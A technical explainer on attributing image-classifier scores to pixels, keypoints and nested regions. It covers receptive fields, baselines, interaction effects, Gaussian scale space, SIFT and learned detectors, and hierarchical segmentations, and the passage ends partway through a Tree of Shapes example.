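# Attributing image classifier decisions to local keypoints and regions at several scales

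## Class scores, local contributions and image scale

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns a number for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat", "bee eater" or "airplane". This number is the class score, or logit, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Nearly all classifiers in use today are neural networks, whose parameters (often tens of millions) are learned from labelled photographs. People can't tell from these parameters why an image received a particular score, so researchers have developed methods that divide the score among parts of the image. Such a division, called an attribution, can show how much the animal's head added to the score for "cat" and that the carpet slightly reduced it. The parts may be single pixels, small patches around distinctive points (keypoints), or regions of any size. Methods differ in how they divide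 both the image and the score.

### From pixels to a class score

To a computer, a colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each. The simplest classifier multiplies every one of those numbers by a weight and adds up the products. If $I_k$ is the $k$-th number in the image $I$, and $w_{ck}$ is its weight for class $c$, the score is

$$f_c(I) = \sum_k w_{ck} I_k .$$

According to *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020), many attribution methods start from this linear case because the problem can be solved exactly. The product $w_{ck} I_k$ is the amount the $k$-th number adds to the score, and these products sum to the full score.

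A linear classifier on raw pixels works poorly because its weights belong to fixed positions, and a cat can be anywhere in the frame. Deep networks first pass the pixels through many layers, but their last step is usually still linear. In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) write this step as $y = a + \sum_d \pi_d h_d$, a constant plus a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers compute. The sum is easy to read, but each feature $h_d$ is a complicated function of many pixels and has no name.

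Each layer of a convolutional network slides small grids of weights (kernels), typically 3 by 3, over its input and records the response at every position. The responses of each kernel form a feature map. A nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, is applied to the maps before they enter the next layer. ResNet and GoogLeNet finish by averaging each map over all positions and feeding the averages into the linear output layer. The older AlexNet has fully connected layers instead. *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (2020) notes this difference because one popular attribution method depends on it. Since an average is a sum over positions, the class score of a ResNet is exactly a constant plus one term for each position in the last feature maps. Whether each term can be read as the contribution of the matching place in the photograph depends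 on how much of the photograph that position draws on.

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input image that can influence its value. Its width follows from the layers below by a short recurrence, which *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, takes from earlier work by Araujo and colleagues:

$$r_{l-1} = s_l\, r_l + (k_l - s_l),$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the kernel in layer $l$ and $s_l$ the stride, the number of pixels by which the kernel moves at each step. One starts from a single unit, $r = 1$, and works back to the image. Three 3-by-3 layers with stride 1 give widths of 3, 5 and finally 7 pixels, the example in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021). A stride of 2 in the layer nearest the image turns the 7 into 11.

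These widths are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that a pixel at the centre of the field reaches the unit along many more paths than a pixel at the rim. Influence therefore falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian, and the effective receptive field, the area that matters in practice, is much smaller than the theoretical one. For $n$ layers of uniform $k$-by-$k$ kernels without nonlinear activations, they derive a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n(k^2-1)/12}$ pixels. Twenty 3-by-3 layers then have a theoretical width of 41 pixels but a standard deviation of under 4. The derivation relies on strong simplifications, but the shape stayed close to Gaussian when they measured random networks with ReLU activations. They also found that the effective field grows during training. A position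 late in a convolutional network thus depends mostly on the part of the image around it, and to some degree on more distant pixels.

The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into square patches, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches of 16 by 16. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds a learned code for the patch's position. It also adds one extra vector to the sequence, the class token, whose final state determines the class scores. In every layer, self-attention adds to each vector a weighted mix of information from all the others. From the first layer on, every patch vector can therefore depend on the entire image, and the vector for the cat's ear may also carry information about the litter box.

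Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Attribution methods can work on either scores or probabilities, but a class's probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. The probability of "cat" may fall only because the score for "dog" rose, even though the evidence for "cat" has not changed.

### A starting value plus contributions

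To say how much a region contributed, one has to say compared with what. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, liken this to blame: people who assign blame to a cause have its absence in mind as the comparison. In their definition an attribution is a list of numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, one for each part of the input, relative to a second input that stands for absence. This second input is the baseline. For object recognition they suggest an all-black image. An attribution has the property of completeness if the contributions account for the entire difference between the two scores:

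$$f_c(I) = f_c(I_0) + a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n .$$

Here $I_0$ is the baseline and $f_c(I_0)$ the starting value. Individual contributions may be negative, as when a region counts against the class.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, because the contributions then add up to approximately the output being explained. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) includes the same condition in its definition of a baseline. The advice suits probabilities better than logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit of zero has no special meaning, and it is safer to state the baseline's logit explicitly.

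The choice of baseline also changes the contributions. In the linear classifier above, the contribution of the $k$-th number becomes $w_{ck}$ times its difference from the baseline. A black pixel then contributes zero against a black baseline, however large its weight, but not against a grey one. Methods that remove whole regions require the same choice, because the removed pixels need replacement values.

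### Evidence that two regions share

Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" is 0 when no part of the cat is visible. Seeing the head adds 2, seeing the body adds 1, and seeing both adds 1 more, perhaps because some feature deep in the network responds only to a head joined to a body. The full picture therefore scores 4. How much of that is due to the head?

Removing the head from the full picture lowers the score from 4 to 1, which suggests that the head contributes 3. Removing the body lowers it from 4 to 2, which suggests that the body contributes 2. These contributions sum to 5, more than the full score of 4, because the point that depends on both regions is counted twice. Adding a single region to an empty picture instead gives the head 2 and the body 1, which leaves that point out. Both approaches are common, and *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists them among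 the ways in which 26 existing methods summarise a region's influence.

| Rule | Head | Body | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one region from the full picture | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Add one region to the empty picture | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Halve the joint point | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Give the joint point to the head | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Give the joint point to the body | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Three of these rules satisfy completeness, and nothing in the classifier's behaviour favours one of the three over the others. The joint point belongs to the pair. Any method that reports one number per region must bring along a rule for splitting it, whether or not its inventors thought of it that way. (Halving is what the Shapley value does with two regions: it averages a region's effect over every order in which the regions could appear.)

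Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, show how general this is. They write a network's output as its value at the baseline, plus the effects of each part alone, plus interaction effects that arise only when several parts are present. They prove that fourteen well-known methods differ essentially in how they distribute these effects. In their toy example, a book adds 3 to the score for "study room", and a book, a desk and a lamp together add 2 more. Removing one object at a time credits the book with 5 and the desk and the lamp with 2 each, which sums to 9 although the score is 5. The overcount grows with the number of parts that share an effect. Deng and colleagues argue that a faithful method must distribute each interaction effect in full, and only among the parts involved. This requirement excludes the rules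 in the table that sum to 5 and 3, but it does not determine which of the others to use.

Sundararajan and colleagues find the same freedom in the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zeros and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Their method attributes the whole change to $x_1$, the smaller value, while a Shapley-type average attributes half to each variable. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

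Completeness is a weak test. An attribution that gave the body 4 and the head 0 would pass it but misdescribe the classifier, since the head alone adds 2 points to the score. Such an attribution lacks faithfulness, which is agreement with what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which deals with language systems, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warns against confusing the two. Lobet and Chiaromonte describe a visual version, in which a map marks one half of the cat's body when the network used the other half. A person checking the map against the photograph would see part of the cat highlighted and be satisfied. Lobet and Chiaromonte call this mismatch a failure of alignment, and they use "faithful" more broadly to cover other virtues, such as whether the marked pixels suffice to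 recover the prediction.

Checking an attribution against the model is harder. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no experiment they could think of could distinguish faults in the attribution method from faults in the network or side effects of altering the image.

### Three things called scale

"Scale" usually means the size of a structure in an image, so a cat's whiskers and its outline have different scales. Researchers measure scale in at least three ways that cannot be converted into one another.

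One measure is blur. The Gaussian scale space of an image $I(x, y)$ is the family of ever smoother copies

$$L(x,y;t) = \iint \frac{1}{2\pi t}\, e^{-(u^2+v^2)/2t}\; I(x-u,\, y-v)\, du\, dv ,$$

in which every pixel becomes a weighted average of its surroundings, with Gaussian weights of variance $t$. At $t = 0$ the copy is the image itself. As $t$ grows, structures much smaller than the standard deviation $\sqrt{t}$ fade out, so at $t = 16$ (a standard deviation of 4 pixels) thin whiskers are gone and the head is still there. Because $t$ is in squared pixels, the same detail in a photograph of twice the resolution vanishes at four times the $t$.

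Lindeberg (2023), in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives*, explains that, under some regularity conditions, the Gaussian is the only smoothing kernel with two properties. Blurring by $t_1$ and then by $t_2$ equals blurring once by $t_1 + t_2$. As $t$ increases, the value at a local brightness maximum never rises and the value at a local minimum never falls, so blurring never sharpens existing spots. A change in the class score between two levels of blur can therefore be attributed to detail that the blur has weakened, although a network trained on sharp photographs may respond oddly to blurred ones. Some attribution methods track the score across this sequence of increasingly blurred images.

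Region area, the number of pixels that receive one common contribution, is another measure and is easy to confuse with blur. An elephant's hide may fill half a photograph while the evidence in it consists of wrinkles three pixels wide, so the region is large but the structure is fine. The opposite is impossible, since a region ten pixels across cannot contain a structure more than ten pixels wide.

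A layer's depth in the network does not determine the scale of the patterns its units respond to, although people often call early layers "fine" and late ones "coarse". Deeper units in a convolutional network have wider receptive fields, but a receptive field only limits where a unit's input can come from. A deep unit may still respond to fur, which is a fine pattern spread over a wide area. In a vision transformer, depth does not even limit the extent of the input.

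### Where, at what scale, and which property

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a photograph that a network classified as a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The attribution map highlighted the head, in particular the black eye and a red stripe. To the extent that the map is faithful, it shows where the evidence was, but not whether the network used the colour of the eye and stripe, their shape, or both. The location was not very informative either, because the maps highlighted the head or upper body for almost every species of bird.

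Blurring the photograph step by step would also show the scale at which the evidence lies, but it may not reveal whether that evidence is shape, texture or colour. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) defines shape as the information in contours and spatial arrangement, texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and colour as chromatic information apart from both. On 800 photographs, Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels cut the paper's texture index to 35 percent of its original value and its shape index to 66 percent. A class score that collapses at this level of blur therefore depended on fine features, which could be fur or a thin outline.

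The distinction matters for a current disagreement. Lindeberg writes that deep networks often seem to classify by very fine-scale information, which he takes to be the texture of surfaces. Burgert and colleagues tested texture and local shape separately. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy after a filter that smooths texture and spares edges, but only 28 percent after they cut each image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. The 80 percent probably overstates how little the network relies on texture, because at almost the same setting the filter left about half of the texture index intact. Still, the two positions are closer than they sound, since a short piece of contour is as fine in scale as a patch of fur. These accuracies are also averages over hundreds of images, so they don't show whether the stripe's red color or its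 outline mattered for one particular woodpecker.

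## Detecting keypoints and their sizes

To attribute part of a classifier's score to the woodpecker's eye, a method first needs a rule for locating the eye and determining its size. One family of rules detects keypoints. A keypoint is a position in an image, usually with a size, where the image is distinctive or where a part of an object lies. Engineers built most keypoint detectors to match photographs, such as two views of the same church tower from different distances, not to explain classifiers. The best-known detector is part of the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), which *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) describes in full. SIFT finds about 2,000 keypoints in a typical image of 500 by 500 pixels.

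### Recovering the size of a blob

SIFT looks for blobs, which are spots brighter or darker than their surroundings. The Laplacian, the sum of an image's second derivatives in $x$ and $y$, measures this contrast. It is negative where a point is brighter than the average of the pixels around it, positive where the point is darker, and zero where the brightness is constant or changes at a steady rate. Blurring flattens an image, so the Laplacian tends to shrink as the variance $t$ of the blur grows. Multiplying by $t$ makes the responses at different blur levels comparable and gives the scale-normalised Laplacian:

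$$t\,\nabla^2 L = t\,(L_{xx}+L_{yy}),$$

where $L_{xx}$ and $L_{yy}$ are the second derivatives of the blurred copy $L$ in the two directions.

To see why $t$ is the right factor, take an image with a single bright blob in the form of a Gaussian with variance $t_0$. Blurring it by $t$ gives a wider Gaussian with variance $t_0+t$, and the normalised response at its centre is

$$t\,\nabla^2 L(0,0;t) = -\frac{t}{\pi\,(t_0+t)^2}.$$

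The derivative of $t/(t_0+t)^2$ is $(t_0-t)/(t_0+t)^3$, which is positive for $t<t_0$ and negative for $t>t_0$, so the response is strongest at $t=t_0$. A detector that tries many amounts of blur and keeps the one with the strongest response recovers the size of the blob. This fails without the factor $t$ because, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Scale-Space Blob Detection* (2023), the plain Laplacian has its extreme value at $t=0$, whatever the size of the blob. Lindeberg gives the same peak at $t_0$ for a detector that uses the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives.

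The normalised response at the peak depends only on contrast. If the centre of the blob is brighter than the background by an amount $A$, the peak response has magnitude $A/2$, whatever the blob's size. The peak is also rather flat. For a blob with $t_0=16$ (a standard deviation of 4 pixels), the response at $t=4$ or $t=64$ is still 64 percent of the maximum. In a real photograph, noise or a neighbouring spot can therefore easily shift the estimated size.

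### The steps of SIFT

SIFT first doubles the width and height of the image and then blurs it repeatedly, so that the blur's standard deviation $\sigma=\sqrt{t}$ grows by a constant factor $k$ from one copy to the next. Lowe starts at $\sigma=1.6$ and takes three steps for each doubling of $\sigma$, which makes $k$ about 1.26. Each time $\sigma$ doubles, SIFT keeps only every second pixel in each row and column and repeats the blurring on the smaller image. Lowe chose three steps by experiment. He rotated and shrank 32 images, added noise to them, and counted how many keypoints reappeared at the same place and size. Finer steps produced more keypoints, but a smaller share of them reappeared.

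The next step subtracts each copy from the next more blurred one:

$$D(x,y,\sigma) = L(x,y;k^2\sigma^2) - L(x,y;\sigma^2) \approx (k-1)\,\sigma^2\,\nabla^2 L .$$

This difference of Gaussians approximates the normalised Laplacian because Gaussian blur obeys the heat diffusion equation, $\partial L/\partial\sigma=\sigma\nabla^2L$, and the blur widths of the two copies differ by $(k-1)\sigma$. The factor $k-1$ is the same at every level, so it does not move the extremes. The subtraction takes very little computation, and the program needs both images anyway. For the Gaussian blob, the difference is strongest at $\sigma^2=t_0/k$, so with Lowe's settings $\sigma$ comes out at about 89 percent of the blob's true standard deviation. This percentage is the same for all blob sizes and does not harm matching, but it matters a little for drawing a region of the right size.

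The program then compares every pixel of every difference image with its 26 neighbours, eight in the same image and nine in each of the images one blur level above and below. A pixel becomes a candidate if its value is larger than all 26 or smaller than all 26. Keypoints need not correspond one to one with parts. Lowe points out that a white disc on black has a single extreme but a very long ellipse has two, one near each end, so a woodpecker's beak could well get two keypoints.

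Many candidates are unreliable. SIFT fits a quadratic function to the values around each one, which refines its position and size, and drops it if the refined value of $D$ is below 0.03 in magnitude (with pixel values between 0 and 1). It also drops points on edges, because noise can easily push such a point along the edge. On an edge, $D$ curves sharply across the edge and hardly at all along it. If $H$ is the 2-by-2 matrix of second derivatives of $D$, and $r$ the largest ratio one tolerates between the two curvatures, a candidate survives only if

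$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(H)^2}{\operatorname{Det}(H)} < \frac{(r+1)^2}{r}.$$

Lowe sets $r=10$, which puts the limit at 12.1; a perfectly round blob scores 4. In his example, a photograph of 233 by 189 pixels, the contrast test reduces 832 candidates to 729, and the edge test reduces those to 536. The edge test is sensible for matching, but it removes the keypoints from long smooth contours, such as the side of a bottle, which may be just what a classifier uses.

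Each surviving keypoint gets an orientation. The program collects the directions of the brightness gradients around it in a histogram with 36 bins, giving more weight to strong gradients and to nearby ones, and uses the highest peak as the orientation. If another peak reaches 80 percent of that height, the program adds a second keypoint with that orientation at the same place and size. This happens at about 15 percent of the points. Someone who wants one contribution per place has to merge these duplicates first.

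Finally, SIFT describes the area around the keypoint with 128 numbers. It places a grid of 16 by 16 samples over the area, rotated to the keypoint's orientation and spaced according to its size, and divides the grid into 16 cells, four on each side. In each cell it sums the gradient strengths in eight directions, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. Adding a constant to the brightness doesn't change them, because gradients are differences between pixels. SIFT then scales the vector of 128 numbers to length 1, which cancels a change of contrast. It also caps every entry at 0.2 and rescales the vector, so that a few very strong gradients cannot dominate. Two keypoints in different photographs match if their vectors are close.

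Lindeberg (2012), in *Scale Invariant Feature Transform*, notes that the original method works on grey-level images, although others later extended the descriptor to colour. The original method could not detect a red stripe on plumage of the same grey value.

### Turning points into regions

An attribution needs a set of pixels for each keypoint, and the keypoint's position and size suggest a circle. People usually draw a detected blob as a circle with a radius proportional to $\sqrt t$. The factor $\sqrt2$ is a natural choice because the normalised Laplacian at the centre of a uniform disc of radius $R$ peaks at $t=R^2/2$, so the circle covers the disc exactly. But these circles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. If two circles both contain an eye, adding their contributions counts the eye twice.

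Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, spread the keypoints over the whole image. They take from SIFT the position $p_i$, the size $s_i$ and the response strength $r_i$ of each keypoint and place a Gaussian on it. Stronger keypoints get more weight. The value of this mixture of Gaussians at pixel $p$ is

$$G(p)=\sum_i \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}\;\frac{1}{2\pi s_i^2}\;e^{-\lVert p-p_i\rVert^2/2s_i^2}.$$

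(Their printed formula treats $x$ and $y$ separately and joins the keypoints with a product sign, where a mixture needs a sum. They also call $s_i$ the variance, although it enters the formula as a standard deviation.)

Keypoint size has a large effect on this map. Suppose a cat's ear tip gives a keypoint of size 4 with response 0.06, and the whole head gives one of size 20 with response 0.04. Their weights are 0.6 and 0.4, but the ear tip's Gaussian is 37.5 times as high as the head's, because the head's weight is spread over 25 times the area. A spot on the map may therefore be bright mainly because the keypoint there is small.

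The mixture does offer a clean way to define regions. At every pixel, each keypoint supplies some fraction of $G(p)$, and these fractions sum to 1. Given an attribution for single pixels, one can divide each pixel's contribution among the keypoints in these proportions. This gives every keypoint a contribution and keeps the total the same. The division depends only on geometry, so it does not resolve how to split evidence that two parts share.

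Wicker and colleagues compute the map from the image without using the classifier, so it is not an attribution, even though it looks like the heat maps that attribution methods produce. It would be the same whether the class was "cat" or "dog", and whether the network was trained or had random weights. It also has no negative values, so it could not show evidence against a class. Wicker and colleagues defend SIFT as a reasonable stand-in for human perception, but even if it is, that concerns the people looking at the picture rather than the classifier.

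### Keypoints from networks and from people

A classifier's own features can also supply keypoints. Benbihi, Geist and Pradalier (2019), in *ELF*, take a network trained for classification, choose one of its layers, and ask which pixels affect that layer most. If $F(I)$ is the list of all values in the layer for the image $I$, their map is

$$S(I)=\left|F(I)^{\mathsf T}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial I}\right| ,$$

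which is the size of the gradient of $\tfrac12\lVert F(I)\rVert^2$ at each pixel. They average it over the colour channels, apply a threshold and some blur, and keep the local maxima. The keypoints have positions but no sizes. Low layers work better for this purpose, since the maps from high layers are too smeared to place a point accurately.

These keypoints depend on the network, but their formula doesn't include a class. A pixel can strongly activate a layer without affecting the score for "cat", if the later layers ignore the features it activates or if their effects cancel. Benbihi and colleagues find that the maxima lie mostly where the image has strong brightness gradients. They suggest that the network has learned to ignore regions useless for its task, but they did not test this. When they replaced the network's gradient with a Laplacian of the image, the keypoints matched about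 as well on HPatches, a benchmark of 116 highly structured scenes (a matching score of 55 against 56). On outdoor webcam pictures with large changes of light, the network's keypoints scored about twice as high. The network therefore improves on simple blob detection, at least when the lighting changes a lot, but the experiment measures only matching and doesn't show whether the points matter for classification.

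*Keypoint Counting Classifiers* (Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2025) finds keypoints by grouping the patch vectors of a vision transformer. This is the first step of a classifier that counts matching keypoints. Two pretrained models outline the object, and a superpixel algorithm, which normally groups pixels of similar colour, groups similar patch vectors inside the outline. With 8 or 12 segments per image, each tends to cover a recognisable part, such as a wing. The centre of each segment becomes a keypoint, which only labels the segment and may lie outside it if the segment is crescent-shaped. Because the outline removes the background, these keypoints cannot show that a classifier relies on water to recognise ducks.

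People can also mark the parts by hand, which gives keypoints with names, such as "left eye" or "nose". Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014), in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, used such annotations for the twenty object classes of the PASCAL VOC 2011 photographs. They trained linear classifiers to name the part at a given position, once from SIFT descriptors and once from the features of a convolutional network trained only to label whole images. The classifiers were correct 56 percent of the time with the best network layer and 51 percent with the best SIFT setting. For cats, the figures were 55 and 40 percent. Units in the best network layer have a receptive field of 131 by 131 pixels, more than half the width of the input, yet their values distinguish an eye from a nose. This fits the finding of Luo and colleagues that the effective receptive field is much smaller than the theoretical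 one.

The network's features therefore contain information about parts. Long and colleagues did not test whether the class score uses this information, since they trained new classifiers on the features instead of examining the original output. Annotated parts are still useful, for instance for checking whether an attribution highlights the places people consider important. But someone has to choose in advance which parts to annotate, and a classifier may use something nobody thought to mark.

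### Where detectors put their points

*Benchmarking KAZE and MCM for Multiclass Classification* (Srivastava, Mukherjee and Lall, 2015) compares SIFT with KAZE, a detector that blurs less across edges and so preserves the outlines of objects. In a few example photographs, SIFT put many keypoints on grass and clouds, while KAZE's clustered around the objects. Across the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, KAZE consistently had a larger share of its keypoints inside the boxes that people had drawn around the objects.

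KAZE was nevertheless less accurate than SIFT when Srivastava and colleagues tested both with a classifier that sorts descriptors into a fixed vocabulary and counts how often each "visual word" occurs. With 60 training samples, KAZE reached 52.9 percent accuracy on the Caltech-256 object photographs, SIFT 57.2 percent, and the two together 59.7 percent. They attribute this to KAZE's concentration on boundaries, which misses detail inside the objects. Another possible explanation is that SIFT's points on grass and clouds helped, since cows stand on grass and aeroplanes fly in front of clouds. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because nobody repeated it without the background points. Under either explanation, the share of keypoints on the object is a poor guide to how much useful evidence they capture.

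Newer detectors are mostly neural networks trained for matching. *Scale-Free Image Keypoints Using Differentiable Persistent Homology* (Barbarani, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2024) reviews them. SuperPoint (2018) was first trained on artificial shapes with marked corners. DISK (2020) and SiLK (2023) use no definition of a keypoint and favour points that are easy to match. ALIKED (2023) uses filters that adapt their shape to the point's surroundings. Most of these networks select the highest value within a patch of preset size. Barbarani and colleagues object that this fixes in advance how densely keypoints can lie and ties them to one scale. Their own detector, MorseDet, learns from each peak's height above the saddle that separates it from its surroundings, regardless of the peak's width. It therefore needs no preset scale, but unlike SIFT, it doesn't output a size for each keypoint.

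In tests by Benbihi and colleagues, the newer, learned detectors did better than hand-designed ones on the general benchmark, but only SIFT kept its matching score on rotated images.

All of these detectors are designed for repeatability, the share of keypoints that reappear in another photograph of the same scene. Benbihi and colleagues point out that a detector could reach 100 percent by marking every pixel, so they add a matching score. They acknowledge that neither number measures how useful a point is for the task at hand. In attribution, a keypoint is useful if it affects the class score, and a detector designed for matching does not measure this. For example, a sharp speck on the carpet can be detected from every angle but contribute nothing to the score for "cat".

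The opposite error, missing a region that affects the classifier's decision, does more damage. A clear sky has constant or slowly changing brightness, so the Laplacian is close to zero and SIFT finds no keypoint there, yet that sky may well raise the score for "airplane". Lindeberg reports in the SIFT article that object classification often works better with descriptors on a dense regular grid than at keypoints alone, because the grid captures more of the image. The areas between keypoints therefore contain useful evidence even for classifiers that use only SIFT descriptors.

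Unnecessary keypoints take computing time and clutter the result, but a faithful method can still give them contributions near zero. If an area such as the sky has no keypoint, its contribution cannot be recorded. Reporting contributions by keypoint therefore requires adding at least one region for all the remaining pixels, or starting from a division that covers the whole image, such as a set of nested regions.

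## Dividing an image into nested regions

Dividing up the whole image ensures that even a featureless sky belongs to some region. In a nested division, small regions lie inside larger ones, and two regions overlap only if one contains the other. The regions therefore form a tree with the whole image as its root. A woodpecker's eye and the head around it can each receive a contribution. Methods differ mainly in where they place the boundaries, and an attribution can't locate evidence more precisely than these boundaries allow.

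### Grids and quadtrees

A quadtree divides an image into four equal quadrants, then each quadrant into four more, down to a minimum size that the user chooses. The divisions do not depend on what the image shows. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2021) uses a quadtree in a method called h-Shap. Each of the four quadrants can be visible or masked, which gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations, so 16 runs of the classifier are enough to calculate the Shapley value of every quadrant. h-Shap subdivides a quadrant only if its Shapley value exceeds a threshold. For an image of $n$ pixels with $k$ relevant regions of the smallest size, it needs at most $16\,k\log_4 n$ runs. In an image of 512 by 512 pixels ($n = 4^9$), finding a single relevant pixel takes at most 144 runs.

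This saving relies on the assumption that an area without evidence has no parts with evidence. Teneggi and colleagues prove their guarantees for yes-or-no tasks in which one positive spot makes the whole image positive, such as finding an infected cell among healthy ones. In ordinary classification, a quadrant might contain equally strong evidence for and against "cat". The evidence then cancels out, so h-Shap does not examine the quadrant's parts.

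Grid lines also cut through objects. h-Shap masks everything outside the quadrant it is examining. If a line runs through the infected cell and the classifier has to see the whole cell, both quadrants look relevant at first. But neither half triggers a response by itself, so the search ends without finding anything.

### Superpixels at several granularities

Superpixels adapt to the picture. The most common algorithm, SLIC, groups pixels that are close both in colour and in position. Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, in *SWAG*, give its distance between a pixel and the centre of a group as

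$$D=\sqrt{\left(\frac{d_c}{w_c}\right)^2+\left(\frac{d_s}{w_s}\right)^2},$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ the distance in pixels, and $w_c$ and $w_s$ set how much each counts. For $K$ superpixels in an image of $N$ pixels, $w_s=\sqrt{N/K}$. With 300 superpixels in an image of 224 by 224 pixels and the usual $w_c=10$, a colour difference of 10 units counts as much as a distance of 13 pixels.

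Nobody knows in advance how many superpixels suit a given image, so *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* (Seo, Oh and Oh, 2018) segments each image five times, into 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 regions. The method hides one region at a time, which takes 62 runs of the classifier, and averages the five resulting maps. In a photograph of two dogs, the 16-region version happened to give each dog its own superpixel. Hiding the Samoyed lowered the probability of "Samoyed" from 70.63 to 0.01 percent, while hiding the other dog or the grass had little effect.

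The individual maps varied greatly with the number of regions. Coarse segmentations captured the overall shape of a large violin, but the smaller Samoyed needed at least 8 regions. Averaging the maps hides this difference, because a pixel's final value no longer shows which region size produced it. The five segmentations also don't form a tree, because the 32 regions don't have to fit inside the 16.

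### Binary partition trees

A binary partition tree guarantees nesting by building large regions out of small ones. It starts with every pixel as its own region and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance, until only the whole image is left. An image of $n$ pixels needs $n-1$ merges and ends up with $2n-1$ regions, about 100,000 for 224 by 224 pixels. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, define the distance between regions $R_1$ and $R_2$ as

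$$d(R_1,R_2)=c^2\cdot a\cdot\sqrt{p}\,.$$

All three quantities describe the merged region. $c^2$ is the sum, over the three colour channels, of the squared difference between the channel's highest and lowest values. The area $a$ makes small regions merge first, which keeps the tree balanced, and the perimeter $p$ favours compact regions.

The colour term has the largest effect. On 100 photographs, Rashid and colleagues measured how well the attributions overlapped with object outlines drawn by people. Removing the colour term reduced the best overlap by 24 percent, while removing the perimeter term reduced it by 4 percent. This shows that colour helps to find objects, but a classifier may use only part of an object or also use the area around it.

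Relying on colour fails when an object has several colours. In an image of a magpie in the snow, for example, the bird's white belly, its black back and a patch of snow might be equally large. If the belly differs from the back by 200 brightness levels in each channel and from the snow by 20, the distance to the back is about 100 times the distance to the snow. The belly then merges with the snow first, and no region in the tree consists of the bird alone.

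To explain a score, ShapBPT starts at the root and keeps splitting the region with the largest contribution until it has used a fixed number of classifier runs. Splitting every region would take far too many runs. By the recurrence that Rashid and colleagues give, ten complete levels take about 700,000. The number of cuts between the root and the object therefore matters. They compared their tree with the SHAP software library's method, which halves rectangles along their longer side, and found that the rectangles needed many more runs for similar results. The classifier in this comparison was a formula that returns the visible share of the object's pixels. This formula favours regions that follow the object's outline, so the tree's advantage may be smaller for a real network.

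Other quantities can replace colour. *Reasoning with trees* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2024) builds hierarchies either from detected edges or from a map of the pixels that most influence the classifier, obtained by tracing the score back through the network. In photographs of cats and dogs, hiding the regions marked as important changed the class predicted by VGG-16, a convolutional network, in 51 percent of images when the hierarchy came from edges and in 63 percent when it came from the influence map. On images of 32 by 32 pixels, the difference shrank to 5 points. Hartley and colleagues add a pixel's influence to the SLIC distance, so that boundaries can also run between important and unimportant areas. Both approaches make the regions reflect what the model uses, but any error in the influence map also affects the regions.

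### The Tree of Shapes

The Tree of Shapes uses neither a grid nor a distance. It collects the dark and bright patches that appear when one cuts a grey-level image at every possible brightness. Géraud, Boutry and colleagues (2022), in *A Proof of the Tree of Shapes in n-D*, start from two families of level sets. If $u(p)$ is the grey value at pixel $p$ and $\lambda$ a threshold, these are

$$[u<\lambda]=\{p : u(p)<\lambda\},\qquad [u\ge\lambda]=\{p : u(p)\ge\lambda\}.$$

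Each set falls into connected components. In the dark sets, two pixels connect only if they share a side, while in the bright sets a shared corner is enough. The next step fills the holes of every component $\Gamma$:

$$\mathrm{Sat}(\Gamma)=\Omega\setminus CC(\Omega\setminus\Gamma,\,p_\infty).$$

Here $\Omega$ is the whole image, $p_\infty$ is a fixed point on its border, and $CC$ is the connected part of the component's surroundings that contains this point. Pixels surrounding a dark component are connected if they share a side or a corner, but those surrounding a bright component must share a side. A component with its holes filled is called a shape. Any two shapes are either separate or nested, so the shapes form a tree.

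A small image shows how this works:

$$u=\begin{pmatrix}5&5&5&5&5&5&5&5\\5&2&2&2&5&7&7&5\\5&2&8&2&5&7&9&5\\5&2&2&2&5&5&5&5\\5&5&5&5&5&5&5&5\end{pmatrix}$$

On the left is a dark ring with a bright centre, like an eye with a reflection. On the right is a bright patch with a brighter pixel. The thresholds from 3 to 9 give these components:

| Level set | Components | Shapes after filling holes |
|---|---|---|
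| $u<\lambda$, $\lambda$ = 3 to 5 | the eight 2s | A: the 3-by-3 square |
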